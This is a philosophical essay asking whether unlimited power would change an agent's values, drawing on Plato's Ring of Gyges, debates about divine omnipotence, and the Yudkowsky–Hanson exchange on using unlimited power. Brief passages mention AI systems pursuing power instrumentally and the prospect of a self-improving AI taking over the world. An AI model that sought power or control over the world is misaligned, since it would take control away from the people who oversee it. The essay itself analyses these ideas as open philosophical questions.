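# Would an agent's values change if it had unlimited power?

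## More options or different wants: the question and its terms

The Ring of Gyges is a story about a shepherd who finds a ring that makes him invisible. Philosophers have used it since antiquity to ask what people would do if nobody could catch or punish them. In Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon tells the story while pressing Socrates to explain why anyone should live justly. The same question applies to any agent, meaning anything that chooses between courses of action, such as a person, a god or an AI system. If an agent gained vastly more power and started to behave differently, the cause might be that it could now do more, that it knew more, or that it had come to want different things. These explanations are easy to confuse because they can all produce the same behavior.

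In Glaucon's story, an earthquake opens the ground where the shepherd is grazing his flock. Tradition calls the shepherd Gyges, though strictly he is an ancestor of Gyges. He climbs down, finds a corpse inside a hollow bronze horse, and takes a gold ring from its hand. Later, sitting among the other shepherds, he happens to turn the ring's setting towards his palm, and they begin to talk about him as if he had left. He experiments until he is sure that turning the ring makes him invisible. Then he becomes one of the messengers to the king, seduces the queen, kills the king with her help and takes the kingdom.

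Glaucon next imagines two such rings, one worn by a just man and one by an unjust man. He predicts that both would take what they liked from the market, enter any house, and kill or free whomever they chose. He concludes that "no one is just of his own will but only from constraint". In his account, justice began as an agreement. People learned that the harm of suffering wrong outweighs the benefit of doing it, so those too weak to do wrong and avoid suffering it agreed to neither do wrong nor suffer it. He thinks a man strong enough to wrong others with impunity would be mad to make that agreement.

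There are three claims here. The first is a prediction that the two men would act alike, and the second is a diagnosis that they wanted the same things all along. Morris and Singpurwalla (2013), in *Ring of Gyges*, point out a third, that the man who uses the ring would be right to do so, since on Glaucon's view of human nature happiness lies in possessions and power. One could accept the prediction and still reject the diagnosis. The shepherd was harmless before he found the ring and became a murderer afterwards. He may always have wanted the kingdom but had no safe way to get it, or he may not have wanted it until he noticed that he could have it. The ring changes what he can get away with, but the story doesn't settle whether it also changes what he wants. He acts at once, which is some evidence for an old desire, since a change of heart usually takes longer. This is weak evidence, though,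 because Glaucon is telling the story to make exactly that point.

Glaucon sees that motives are hard to infer from behaviour. A man known for being just receives honours and gifts, so onlookers cannot tell whether he cares about justice or about the rewards. Glaucon therefore proposes a harsher test, in which the just man is given the worst possible reputation and suffers for it until he dies, to see whether he remains just.

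Socrates eventually replies that justice is a condition of the soul in which reason rules the competitive and bodily desires, and that it is to the soul what health is to the body. He says a man in that condition would be the least likely to embezzle a deposit or betray a friend, and ought to act justly whether or not he has the ring. Morris and Singpurwalla report a long-standing worry that someone whose reason only works out how to satisfy desires might well conclude that a discreet theft is the best way to satisfy them.

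### A model of choice

The disagreement is easier to state with a simple model. An agent has an option set $O$, which is the list of outcomes open to it. It also has beliefs $B$ and values $V$, and it picks the outcome that its values rank highest given its beliefs:

$$o^{*} = \underset{o \in O}{\arg\max}\; V(o \mid B)$$

Here $V(o \mid B)$ is how highly the agent rates the outcome $o$ given its beliefs $B$, "arg max" means "the item with the highest rating", and $o^{*}$ is the agent's pick. Capability is what an agent can bring about if it chooses to, so an agent that gains capability gets a longer list $O$. Perspective is the beliefs, wants and habits of attention that the agent bases its choices on. A change of perspective may leave $O$ unchanged.

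An agent's values are the subset of its wants that it holds for their own sake. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) makes the same distinction for AI systems, between final goals, which an agent values for their own sakes, and instrumental goals, which it pursues because they help with other goals. The distinction matters here because instrumental wants change when an agent's options change. A woman who is saving for an operation stops caring about her savings account once a relative pays the surgeon, but her values have not changed. An agent with unlimited power would presumably lose interest in money, allies and locks, which most people now want badly. This would be a large change in its wants, but it would not be evidence that its values had changed.

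In this model, an outcome includes what happens to the agent afterwards. The shepherd could always have attacked the king, but the ring adds the option of attacking him and living to enjoy the throne. Suppose three shepherds rate the outcomes as follows (the numbers are invented).

| Shepherd | Keeps his flock | Takes the kingdom and hangs for it | Takes the kingdom unpunished |
|---|---|---|---|
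| Covetous all along | 3 | −10 | 8 |
| Corrupted by the ring | 3 | −10 | 1 before the ring, 8 after |
| Just all along | 3 | −10 | 1 |

Without the ring, the option in the last column is unavailable, and all three men keep their flocks. With it, the covetous man and the corrupted man both take the kingdom, and only the just man goes on herding. Glaucon holds that everyone is like the covetous man, while Socrates holds that a just man is possible. In this exchange, neither considers the man whom the ring corrupts, though he acts just as the covetous man does, with or without the ring. The two men differ only in how they rated taking the kingdom before they had the ring, when neither could take it.

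Plato would not have accepted the model as it stands. His Socrates divides the soul into reason, spirit (the part that loves victory and honour) and appetite, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato's Ethics and Politics in The Republic* notes that each part has its own beliefs, emotions and desires. It warns against reading Plato's "beliefs" as inert pictures of the world and his "desires" as blind pushes. Such a soul may have no single ranking $V$ to consult. Socrates says that the tyrant's soul, taken as a whole, does what it wishes least of all, because desire drives it about like a gadfly. Another weakness is that the formula needs a rating for every item on the list. Most people have never considered most of what unlimited power would put within their reach, and they may have no view yet on some of it. The agent would then be forming a value for the first time, and it is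 a little arbitrary whether to call that a change. The formula is therefore best used to ask, whenever someone says that power would make an agent act differently, which symbol is supposed to have changed.

### What comes with power

In stories of great power, several things tend to change at once for the hero or tyrant. He gets more options, nobody can hold him to account, he often learns a great deal, and his mind may be altered too. Each of these can change his conduct on its own.

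The ring of Gyges gives its wearer surprisingly few options. He still has to walk to the palace, win over the queen and do the killing by hand, and he can't heal the sick or end a drought. In a reply to Glaucon summarised by Morris and Singpurwalla, the philosopher David Gauthier adds that the wearer would still need companionship and cooperation, which invisibility can't supply. Unlimited power is a much stronger idea: the ability to bring about any consistent outcome one wills, without effort or loss, and with no one able to prevent or punish it. The word "consistent" rules out contradictions such as square circles. Theologians' omnipotence is similar but not identical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's discussion of omnipotence assumes that no agent could bring about just any state of affairs. Its most general definition is that a being is omnipotent if no possible being has more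 overall power. A being could meet that standard and still lack a particular ability that a weaker being has. Neither definition mentions what the being wants. A being with unlimited power and no values would bring about nothing, because it would will nothing.

The ring's main effect is to free its wearer from accountability. In the formula, this freedom counts as one more addition to $O$, but it deserves separate treatment because the outcomes it adds are ones that other people would otherwise have prevented or punished. If an agent behaves worse after gaining it, fear was probably part of what restrained the agent before. Gaining the power to cure a disease doesn't test for this. Plato also gives a case in which an agent loses this freedom. Socrates imagines a god who takes a rich man with fifty or more slaves out of the city and sets him down, with his family and his slaves, in a wilderness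 where no free man could come to his aid. The master would at once start to flatter some of his slaves, make them promises and set them free, "though nothing would be further from his wish". His conduct would improve greatly without any change in his wants, so an observer who met him only in the wilderness would mistake him for a liberator.

David Hume suggests a less sinister reason why people might act differently once they are no longer accountable. In a passage that Morris and Singpurwalla quote, he imagines creatures who are rational but too weak ever to make humans feel their resentment. He thinks humanity would oblige people to treat these creatures gently, but justice would not restrain them, because justice belongs among beings of roughly equal strength. The ring gives Gyges a somewhat similar advantage over other people. If Hume is right, a man who put on the ring could stop respecting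 his neighbours' property while keeping all his old values, including his kindness. He would have lost only the conditions under which fair dealing had made sense to him. Kantians, who hold that every rational being owes every other just treatment, would say he was mistaken about what he owed.

Knowledge works through $B$. Near the end of the *Republic*, Plato describes souls choosing their next lives from patterns laid out on the ground. The man who draws the first lot takes the greatest tyranny without examining it. When he looks it over at leisure, he finds that it includes eating his own children, and he beats his breast and laments. Nothing suggests that his values changed in between. He had an enormous option but poor information, and he regretted his choice once he knew more. Plato adds that in his previous life this man had lived in a well-ordered city and had been virtuous, though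 only by habit, which is awkward for anyone who judges character by record.

The remaining possibility is that power alters the agent's mind, and only this would change $V$ directly. Tolkien's ring in *The Lord of the Rings* slowly corrupts whoever keeps it, whereas the ring of Gyges, as far as Glaucon tells us, only hides its wearer. Plato's account of the tyrant is a mixed case. Socrates says that a man of tyrannical temper who comes to rule grows more tyrannical the longer he rules, and that ruling makes him more envious, faithless and unjust than he was. So power does change him, but by strengthening tendencies he already had. The example also falls short of unlimited power, since Socrates' tyrant lives in terror of everyone around him, and that fear may cause some of the change.

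A story that combines all of this can't show which part changed the character's behavior. If an emperor who is worshipped as a god turns cruel, he may be cruel because he has armies, because no court can try him, because his spies tell him what people say in private, or because years of flattery have spoiled him. Only the last explanation requires a change in his values.

### Acting differently and wanting differently

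"Would it act differently?" is a question about the agent's pick, $o^{*}$, and "Would its values change?" is a question about $V$, so they can have different answers. An office cleaner who wins the lottery and quits her job acts differently, but her values haven't changed. She cleaned offices only for the wage, which she no longer needs. A man who visits his elderly aunt every Sunday in the hope of inheriting her house, and who comes to love her over the years, has gained a new value even though his visits continue as before. Someone who observed only the visits would miss this change, at least until the aunt changed her will to leave the house to somebody else and he kept coming.

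An agent with unlimited power would almost certainly act differently, because it would have many more outcomes to choose from and its old choice would be very unlikely to still rank highest. Whether its values would change is a harder question, and a change in conduct is very little evidence that they would.

The work therefore has to start by separating what an agent could do from what it would do, because much talk about power slides from the first to the second. The next question is how much an agent's conduct under limits reveals about its values, given that nobody has observed conduct without limits. After that, one can look for changes in the mind itself, with the help of experiments on people who hold power, and ask whether learning more and thinking harder would change an agent's values even if power did not. Some philosophers would consult an idealised advisor, an imagined version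 of the agent with full information and no errors of reasoning, but describing this advisor without also giving it extra power takes some care. With AI systems, one can also test the system before anyone gives it the power.

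## Separating what an agent can do from what it would choose

People who say that an agent can do something usually mean that it would succeed if it chose to. Philosophers have turned this thought into a definition, which they call the conditional analysis of ability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) states it in terms of trying: S has the ability to do A if and only if S would do A if S tried to. Other versions put choosing in place of trying, and the same points apply to them:

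$$S \text{ can do } A \iff (S \text{ chooses } A \;\square\!\!\rightarrow\; S \text{ does } A)$$

The arrow with the box means "if this were so, that would be so". On this definition, a pianist reading the newspaper beside her piano can play a sonata, because she would play one if she chose to. A man who has never touched a piano can't, because he would fail even if he chose to. The definition also determines an agent's option set $O$, which contains every outcome the agent would bring about if it chose to, however unlikely that choice is. For example, nearly everyone's option set includes poisoning the neighbour's dog, even though very few people would choose to do it.

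The encyclopedia also separates general ability from specific ability. A trained tennis player who is miles from any court has the general ability to serve, but she has the specific ability only when she is standing on the line with a racket and a ball. The option set concerns specific ability because it covers what the agent can do now. A player can therefore gain power by learning a skill or by getting a racket, and neither has to change what she wants to do.

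In 1968 the philosopher Keith Lehrer described a case that counts against the conditional analysis. A man has a phobia of red sweets, and someone holds out a bowl of them. He would take one if he chose to, since nothing is wrong with his arm, but he is too afraid to make that choice. According to the conditional analysis he can take a sweet, though most people would say he can't.

The definition covers only what happens after a choice, so it doesn't tell us whether a man with a phobia can make the choice. Adding that he must also be able to choose would make the definition circular. Applying the analysis again, this time to his ability to choose, yields only "he would choose it if he chose to choose it", which leaves open whether he can choose to choose it. Some philosophers now define an ability as a disposition to act when one tries to, but Vetter and Jaster (2017) argue in *Dispositional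 accounts of abilities* that this approach faces some of the old problems.

The man with the phobia doesn't fit the formula for choice either. The formula assumes that an agent can always pick whatever it ranks highest, but he may love sweets and rank eating one above all his other options, yet be unable to choose it.

### When "I can't" describes a character

According to legend, Martin Luther told the assembly that wanted him to recant, "Here I stand; I can do no other." He was presumably physically able to recant. In his 1982 essay *The Importance of What We Care About*, Harry Frankfurt calls this kind of constraint volitional necessity. A person cares about something so much that he can't bring himself to act against it. Frankfurt distinguishes this from addiction. An addict may fight his craving, lose, and think of it as a force alien to himself, whereas Luther doesn't fight what constrains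 him and wouldn't want to be rid of it.

A person can be wrong about where these limits are. In a later essay, Frankfurt describes a mother who decides, after careful thought, to give up her child for adoption, but finds when the moment comes that she can't go through with it. She may have been mistaken about what she most wanted, or right about what was best but unable to will it. An observer couldn't tell which, and perhaps she couldn't either.

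Bernard Williams, in *Moral Incapacity* (1993), discusses the "I can't" that a person reaches by deliberating. A woman whom the police ask to inform on a friend might weigh the reasons on each side and conclude "I can't do it". She is reporting both a decision and something about herself. Williams contrasts this moral incapacity with physical incapacity. A man who can't lift a car may try and fail. The woman would probably succeed if she tried to inform on her friend, but doing so knowingly and on purpose would show that she had been capable of it after all.

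Unlimited power would probably end the phobia but leave Luther's moral incapacity in place. The man with the phobia can't will to take a red sweet, but he can will to stop being afraid of them, which is a consistent outcome. He would presumably remove his fear first and then take a sweet. Luther could remove his scruples in the same way, but he would have to want to, and the scruples are what he cares about. Many real cases are in between, such as a drinker who is half ashamed of his drinking and half fond of it, and it is hard to say what he would do with the power to change himself.

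### Could an all-powerful and good being do evil?

Human examples are messy because people have limited power and mixed feelings. Theologians have long discussed a simpler case, a being whom nothing external can obstruct and whose character never wavers. Lactantius, a Christian writer of the early fourth century, credits Epicurus with an argument about such a being. If God wants to remove evils but can't, he is weak; if he can but doesn't want to, he is spiteful; and if he neither wants to nor can, he is both. But if he both wants to and can, where do evils come from? David Hume later presented the argument in English, with a God who is "willing" but not "able", or "able" but not "willing".

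The problem of evil is perhaps the oldest clear form of the distinction between what an agent can do and what it would choose. It treats the two as independent, so a god who leaves a plague alone may lack the power to end it or the wish to. The argument leaves out a god who doesn't know about the plague, and one who is able and generally willing to end it but has a reason to hold back. The philosopher Alvin Plantinga's free-will defence adds that some good outcomes depend on what people freely choose, so even an omnipotent God can't simply produce them.

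Epicurus asked why a god who could do good doesn't, but modern philosophers have argued more about whether a good God could do evil. Nelson Pike raised the problem in 1969, and Flint and Freddoso's *Maximal Power* (1983) summarises his argument. Suppose an omnipotent being can bring about any state of affairs that one can describe without contradiction. Some of these states of affairs are so bad that anyone who brought them about would deserve blame. An omnipotent being is therefore able to act in a way that deserves blame.

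Pike accepts this result and concludes that the person who is God is able to sin. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Omnipotence*, he softens this conclusion by treating "God" as something like a title that only a morally perfect being can hold. No bachelor is married, but any bachelor could marry and would then stop being one. In the same way, "God sins" is necessarily false, but the individual who holds the title could sin and would then no longer deserve it.

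Peter Geach thought this plainly unorthodox and instead gave up the claim that God is omnipotent. He calls God "almighty", meaning that God has power over all things, is the source of all power, and has intentions that nothing can thwart. There may still be many things an almighty God can't do, and sinning is one of them. Peter van Inwagen makes the standard complaint that this describes God's relation to other things but not what God is able to do, so a being that could create only pebbles might qualify as almighty.

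Sin is in the option set of Pike's God, who never chooses it, but not in the option set of Geach's God. The two gods would always behave identically.

Flint and Freddoso try to reconcile omnipotence with an inability to sin. An agent strongly actualises an outcome by causing it, and weakly actualises it by arranging a situation in which someone else will freely produce it. In their example of weak actualisation, a mother gets her son to choose Rice Krispies by offering him only those and the Raisin Bran he hates. They define a being as omnipotent at a given time, roughly, if it can bring about, in either way, whatever anyone could bring about at that time, given the history of the world so far and the facts about what other agents would freely choose.

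On Flint and Freddoso's account, God has the power to actualise the torture of a child. God would do so weakly, by allowing a free person to commit it, and could be justified if that world turned out better overall than the alternatives. Some states of affairs are too terrible to be justified this way. Flint and Freddoso reply that if God exists necessarily and is good in every possible world (every complete way things could have been), then no possible world contains such states of affairs, and omnipotence doesn't require the power to do what isn't possible.

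### Morriston's argument

Morriston (2001), in *Omnipotence and necessary moral perfection*, thinks that none of this works. He lets E stand for some evil that a perfectly good God would never bring about. If God is necessarily good, meaning good in every possible world, his argument runs:

1. If God is necessarily morally perfect, there is no possible world in which God brings about E.
2. If God is omnipotent, God has the power to bring about E.
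3. If God has the power to bring about E, there is some possible world in which God brings about E.

If all three premises are true, God can't be both omnipotent and necessarily good.

Someone who accepts weak actualisation might say that a perfect God sometimes does bring about E, since God allows free people to do terrible things. Morriston replies that if he can bake a cake from scratch and you can only ask him to bake one, the two of you don't have equal power over cakes. Likewise, an omnipotent being should be able to bring about E directly. He also changes E to something worse, "all innocent creatures being maliciously tortured forever", which no greater good could excuse causing or even allowing.

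Another reply is to deny that omnipotence requires power over E. Edward Wierenga holds that an omnipotent being need not be able to do what its essential properties rule out. The usual objection uses McEar, an imaginary man whose nature allows him to scratch his left ear and do nothing else. He can do everything his nature allows, so on Wierenga's account he seems to be omnipotent. Wierenga answers that no such man is possible. Morriston is willing to grant this, but he says we can tell that McEar isn't omnipotent just from hearing that he can only scratch his ear, without asking whether the limitation is part of his essence.

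He is equally unconvinced by the reply that E is impossible. On that view E is impossible only because God can't allow it, so the reply uses one thing God can't do to excuse another. Suppose God had an essential horror of chiliagons (figures with a thousand sides). Chiliagons would then be impossible, but most people would still think that a God who couldn't tolerate one was not all-powerful. The defender can say that no God could have such a horror, which may be true, but it is hard to see how anyone would know.

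The remaining option is to deny that an agent who has a power could possibly use it. Morriston finds this the most plausible line of attack, and he is right, because everyone distinguishes lacking the power to do something from being unable to bring oneself to do it. A paralyzed man can't commit a rape, and neither can a man who could never bring himself to, but only the first lacks the physical power. God can presumably make a child and a cattle prod and put them wherever he likes for as long as he likes, so it seems odd to say that he lacks the power to torture the child. Perhaps he has that power but is too good ever to use it.

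In *Giving Up Omnipotence*, Hill resists the idea of a power that its owner could never use. He considers a president with a button that sets off enough bombs to destroy the earth, in a world where a good God exists necessarily and would always step in. One could say the president has a power that he can never successfully exercise. Hill thinks one could equally well say that he lacks the power to destroy the earth, and he prefers this description because most philosophers assume that a power must be one that somebody could exercise. The example isn't quite parallel to God's own case, though, because God stops the president from outside, whereas God is held back by his own character.

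### Conditional power and basic power

Morriston answers that "power" has two meanings here. Thomas Aquinas had allowed that God can do evil if he wills it, in the sense that a man has four feet if he is a donkey. The "if" part is impossible, but the whole conditional is true. Morriston calls this conditional power, which a person has over an outcome if she would bring it about by choosing it. This is the conditional analysis of ability again, and it can't explain the power to choose, because people normally just choose, without first choosing something else. So there must also be basic power, the power to will the outcome in the first place. Timpe (2018) describes a parallel distinction between formal freedom, the freedom to will, and material freedom, the further ability to carry out what one has willed.

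Morriston argues that conditional power, the power to succeed in whatever one chooses to do, doesn't by itself make a being all-powerful. He imagines a being, B, who has unlimited conditional power but suffers from a kind of mental paralysis. She could do almost anything if she could only decide what to do. In another version, B has an irrational aversion to purple. She would succeed in making a purple shirt if she chose to, but she can't choose to. Surely neither version of B is all-powerful.

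The most important being in Morriston's argument is D, who has as much conditional power as possible and a great deal of basic power, but can will only what is evil or what some other evil requires. D can easily torture children, but he can't bring himself to make a sunset or a symphony unless he knows that some outweighing evil depends on it. Morriston thinks D clearly isn't omnipotent, because D lacks a kind of control over himself. He argues that the traditional God is equally restricted in the opposite direction, so if D isn't omnipotent, God isn't either.

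This is persuasive as a point about the word "omnipotent", but less so as a claim that D lacks something he could use. Morriston calls him a slave to his own evil passions, which suggests a D who would like to make a sunset but whose passions force him back to cruelty. That D would resemble the man with the phobia. But the description also allows a wholehearted D who has never wanted a sunset and doesn't want to want one. Saying that this D "cannot choose" good only describes how firmly he prefers evil. Giving him more basic power would mean making it possible for him to want something else, so the power he lacks is the possibility of having different values. The paralysed B is different, because she may have clear values but be unable to make choices based on them.

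Hill adds that each of God's essential properties, not only goodness, takes away some ability. A God who necessarily knows everything can't believe that 2 + 2 = 5, and an eternal God can't destroy himself. Hill proposes dropping the claim that God is omnipotent and saying instead that God is as powerful as his other perfections allow. He points out that a theist who does this can still agree with a traditional theist about everything God can and can't do. If this is right, much of the dispute is about whether to call God "omnipotent".

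### Does absolute power perfect?

Mawson (2002), in *Omnipotence and necessary moral perfection are compatible*, makes the bolder claim that omnipotence guarantees goodness. He starts from Aquinas's view that being able to sin is being able to fall short. On this view, God isn't weaker for being unable to sin, just as a chess player isn't weaker for never overlooking a mate in one. Morriston had anticipated this reply and said that few modern theists could use it, because they explain evil by saying that people freely and knowingly choose it, which seems to make choosing evil a genuine power.

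Mawson agrees that people knowingly choose evil, and he gives an example. Mr A wants to leave his wife for Ms B. A divorce would cost him half his assets, whereas his wife's death would bring him her life insurance. She can't swim. He weighs the probabilities, takes her out on their yacht, and pushes her overboard where nobody can see. Mr A knows that murder is wrong and isn't in the grip of passion. He has decided that his happiness outweighs the wrong. So besides ignorance and weakness of will, wrongdoing can come from a desire that the agent thinks reasonable and believes he can't satisfy without doing wrong.

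Mawson argues that God isn't ignorant or weak-willed, and that he never needs to use wicked means, because he can reach any reasonable end without them. God therefore has most reason not to do evil and nothing to gain by it, so saying that he couldn't do it hardly makes him sound weak. Mawson concludes that while power may corrupt, "absolute power perfects, necessarily".

The part about means is right, and it matters beyond theology. If Mr A had unlimited power, he would have no motive for the murder, because he could have any amount of money and be rid of his marriage without touching his wife. He would behave much better without being a better man, since he would care as little about her as before. Unlimited power would remove the conflict between what he wants and what he ought to do without changing his values.

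D's case is different because he wants suffering for its own sake, and no amount of power could give him that without somebody suffering. The same is true of more familiar wishes, such as wanting revenge or wanting to be above other people. To cover D, Mawson has to say that moral reasons really are stronger and that a perfectly reasonable being would see this and act on it, which would make D ignorant or unreasonable. This may be true, but the conclusion then depends on knowledge, rationality, and a claim about which reasons there are, rather than on power. (Richard Swinburne's argument that a free and all-knowing being must be good depends on a similar claim about reasons.) Someone who thinks that an agent's reasons come from what it already wants won't accept that D is making a mistake.

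A more recent definition keeps willing and achieving apart from the start. Pearce and Pruss (2012), in *Understanding omnipotence*, observe that human power has two sorts of limit: people aren't fully free in what they will, and they can't always carry out what they have willed. An omnipotent being would have neither limit. It would have perfect freedom of will and perfect efficacy of will. Pearce (2017), in *Counterpossible Dependence and the Efficacy of the Divine Will*, gives the formal condition for a being $x$ to have perfect efficacy, where $p$ is any proposition at all and the plain square means "necessarily":

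$$\forall p\;\; \square\big[(x \text{ wills } p)\;\square\!\!\rightarrow\;(x \text{ intentionally brings about } p)\big]$$

On Pearce's view, an omnipotent being has conditional power over everything, meaning that if it wills something, its willing is enough to make it so. A golfer lacks this power because he can decide to sink a putt and still miss, since the outcome also depends on the putter, the ball and the wind, which aren't part of his will. Pearce also considers what it would mean for God to will something absurd, such as that every necessary truth be false. He says that to imagine this, we have to imagine God with a different character or different knowledge, but not any change in how effective God's will is.

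This definition shows how separate power and values are. The condition on efficacy doesn't limit what a being wills. A kind god, a cruel one and one obsessed with thousand-sided polygons could each meet it, though not in the same universe if they willed conflicting things. Whether the condition on freedom rules any of them out depends on what perfect freedom is. If it means being able to will anything, a necessarily good God fails the condition, which is Morriston's problem again. If it means that nothing alien interferes with the will, the paralysed B fails, but a wholehearted D seems to pass along with God. The definition excludes D only if freedom includes seeing what is good and responding to it, which makes goodness part of the definition.

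Unlimited power meets only the efficacy half of this definition. In *Can an omnipotent being truly want?*, Smith and Stairs (2007) both think that such a being can want things. Smith's reason is that a being with an unlimited ability to serve its desires can still have desires. He adds that a being wouldn't know how best to pursue what it wants just because it was omnipotent.

### Finding the obstacle

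When someone claims that an agent "cannot" do something, we can ask whether the obstacle is in the world, in the agent's knowledge or in its will, and then whether more power would remove it. For example, a night clerk at a bank who says he can't empty the safe might mean any of several things.

| His reason | Where the obstacle is | Would unlimited power remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| The safe is locked | World | Yes |
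| The police would catch him | World | Yes |
| He doesn't know the combination | Knowledge | Yes, since he can will the door open without it |
| He panics in the vault and hates himself for it | Will, against his own wishes | Probably, since he can will the panic away |
| The money isn't his | Will, in line with his values | No, unless he wants to become someone who would take it |

Fear of the police counts as an external obstacle, just as the threat of hanging did for the covetous shepherd before he found the ring. The clerk's ignorance also needs careful treatment, because an agent with unlimited power doesn't need to know how to get something but still needs to know what it is getting. The man in Plato's myth who chose the greatest tyranny learned only afterward what he had chosen.

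People rarely know which reason applies, and the clerk may not know either. Changing one thing at a time helps. If he still leaves the money alone when the door is open and nobody could ever find out, the lock and the police weren't what stopped him. Researchers who test AI systems make the same distinction when they measure propensity (how likely a system is to do something it can do) separately from capability.

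The most common misuse of the check is to record a firm character as a lack of power. Hill describes a Hercules who is as strong as a person can be, has promised not to lift any ten-pound stone, and is so honest that he can't break a promise. Someone tests his strength by asking him to lift a ten-pound stone, and he doesn't. If the tester writes down "cannot lift ten pounds", he will badly underestimate Hercules, who can lift an ox. He will also expect a stronger Hercules to lift the stone, though extra strength would make no difference. And if the person who received the promise releases Hercules from it, Hercules will lift the stone, and the tester will wrongly conclude that he has grown stronger.

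## Inferring conduct under unlimited power from conduct under limits

Nobody has ever had unlimited power, so any prediction about it has to start from how an agent behaves with less. This is difficult because a choice reveals only a little about the values behind it. When an agent picks $o^{*}$ from its option set $O$, we learn that it rates $o^{*}$ at least as highly as everything else in $O$:

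$$V(o^{*} \mid B) \ge V(o \mid B) \quad \text{for every } o \in O$$

We learn nothing about how it rates outcomes outside $O$, and those are the outcomes that more power would add.

Suppose three agents each divide a budget between themselves ($x$) and others ($y$). P values $\min(x,10) + 0.5y$, so each unit it keeps is worth 1 to it until it has 10 units and nothing after that, while each unit that goes to others is always worth a half. Q values $x + 0.5y$, so each unit it keeps is worth 1 to it no matter how many it has. R has P's values while it is poor and Q's values once it is rich.

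P, Q and R all keep everything when the budget is 10, because each values a unit kept twice as much as a unit given away. Someone could watch them for years at that budget without finding any difference. With a budget of 1,000, P keeps 10 and gives away 990, while Q and R keep it all.

P's values never changed, but it had never had an eleventh unit to give away before. An observer would probably say that wealth had made it generous. R's values did change, but its conduct doesn't show it, because R keeps everything both before and after it becomes wealthy. We also can't tell from the outcome alone whether wealth revealed what an agent had always wanted, as with Q, or changed what it wanted, as with R.

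### A promise made before the money arrives

We can distinguish Q from R with a test, but only while they are still poor. Before the 1,000 arrives, we let each agent choose whether to make a binding promise to keep only 10 and give away the rest. Suppose R foresees that wealth will change it. By its present values, keeping all 1,000 is worth only 10, while keeping 10 and giving away 990 is worth $10 + 0.5 \times 990 = 505$, so R makes the promise. Q also values the promise at 505, but it values keeping everything at 1,000, so it refuses.

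| Agent | Conduct with 1,000 and no promise | Worth of that, by its values when poor | Worth of the promise, by its values when poor | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | Keeps 10, gives 990 | 505 | 505 | Doesn't care |
| Q | Keeps 1,000 | 1,000 | 505 | Refuses |
| R | Keeps 1,000 | 10 | 505 | Accepts |

R would even give its whole current budget of 10 for the chance to sign. P would give nothing, and Q would want compensation for losing 495.

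The test assumes that R foresees its change. If R wrongly expects to stay the same, it thinks it will give away the 990 anyway, so it is as indifferent to the promise as P. Offering each agent one unit to sign partly fixes this. P then signs, and so does R whether or not it foresees its change, while Q still refuses. But this version can't distinguish P from an R that wrongly expects to stay the same.

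R must also judge the future by its present values. Some people instead think they should have whatever they come to want later. If R thought this way, it would refuse, as Q does. Agents that refuse must also still get the money. If Q suspects that only those who sign will get the 1,000, it will sign, because 505 is more than the 10 it has now. An agent may also refuse to bind itself because of its beliefs rather than its values. For example, it may expect to learn something relevant, such as that large gifts harm the people who receive them.

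The promise must also be one that the agent can't break. A trustee could hold the 990, but no trustee could enforce a promise made by an agent with unlimited power, because the agent could undo it. To be binding, the promise would have to remove some of the power before the agent received it. The agent's answer would still be informative, but an agent that accepted would never have unlimited power.

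### Asking someone directly

We can also ask people what they would do with unlimited power. In December 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, asked the economist Robin Hanson what he would do if someone granted it to him. The question appeared in *Not Taking Over the World*, a post on the blog they shared, after Hanson had accused Yudkowsky of trying to take over the world. Yudkowsky thought that an AI might one day improve itself extremely fast, and that anyone who managed to specify its goals would then have to work quite hard to avoid taking over the world.

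One possible answer is "nothing". Yudkowsky replies with Epicurus's argument about the god who could prevent evil and doesn't, and with the computer scientist Peter Norvig's remark that "refusing to act is like refusing to allow time to pass". Someone who could cure every disease and doesn't has decided that the sick will stay sick. Yudkowsky grants that murderers would still be responsible for their murders, and that it would be a stretch to say that someone who did nothing had "taken over the world". He thinks doing nothing wouldn't be the best use of unlimited power, but that it would be right for someone who didn't trust themselves not to destroy the world. Like R, such a person expects to misuse the power and gives it up in advance.

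He then goes through the excuses that people with limited power can offer. A ruler may say he had to crush his enemies, but with unlimited power they are no threat, so he has no defence if he treats them with less than the utmost consideration. He may say he has to watch and restrain his subjects in case they rebel, but if he does this when no rebellion could succeed, he is simply a tyrant who enjoys power. Nor can he say he wanted to help but couldn't. His only remaining excuse for not helping is that he shouldn't, which is harder to establish.

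Yudkowsky supposes that the power is perfectly precise, so its holder can't use side effects as an excuse for inaction. Lawmakers today might say that they can't protect everyone else's rights without also protecting the right of "Fred the Deranged" to give himself electric shocks all day. Someone with unlimited power could protect everyone's rights except Fred's, so if he leaves Fred alone, he must think that is right. He can let other people decide, but he is then responsible for that choice and should at least explain how it differs from doing nothing.

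The question is also hard for people who have only ever wanted more of something. In his youth, Yudkowsky thought the best plan was to become as intelligent as possible as quickly as possible. When he imagined having infinite computing power, he realized that he could always make his mind larger, so "more" couldn't be the purpose of his life. He had to ask how fast it would be good for a mind to grow. Population raises the same problem. Someone who would create a quadrillion people has to explain why he wouldn't create a quintillion, and he ends up asking what makes a single life worth living. Similarly, P and Q both want more while they have less than 10, and an observer has to see them with a larger budget to learn that P would stop.

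All these excuses involve obstacles outside the agent's will, so removing the obstacles exposes its values. Some conflicts remain, though, because even unlimited power can't produce inconsistent outcomes. One reader of the post pointed out that giving each individual whatever they want would destroy every collectivist or traditional way of life, and that people who valued those ways of life would curse you for it. Any single utopia would anger those who wanted a different one. Another reader answered that you could make everybody happy and reprogram them to approve. A third replied that this would mean taking over the world more completely than anyone ever has. A fourth suggested that the right test is whether people would accept the plan if you described it to them beforehand. That is a better test than whether anyone complains afterwards, since destroying the earth would also leave nobody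 to complain.

In the exchange that Yudkowsky reprinted, Hanson first replied about a slightly different situation, in which a ring of power sits on a pedestal with a dozen people around it. If they couldn't make a deal and he thought he would use the ring better than whoever would otherwise grab it, he says he would grab it himself. He accepts that the others might treat this as an act of war and kill him before he reached it. Once he had the ring, he would think very carefully, decide whom to ask for advice, and listen to them.

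Yudkowsky objected that the ring was already in Hanson's hand and that asking for advice was an evasion. He asked what Hanson would tell the economist Tyler Cowen if Cowen had the ring and Hanson were one of his advisors. Hanson said he would advise "no sudden moves". He didn't know what he would conclude after thinking carefully, since otherwise he wouldn't need to think, and he saw little point in working out an answer now to a problem that would probably never arise. Another reader protested that about 100 people die every minute. Others replied that someone with unlimited power could bring the dead back, or freeze the world while he thought. If so, delay does no lasting harm and Hanson's caution is hard to fault, but we can infer little from it about what he wants.

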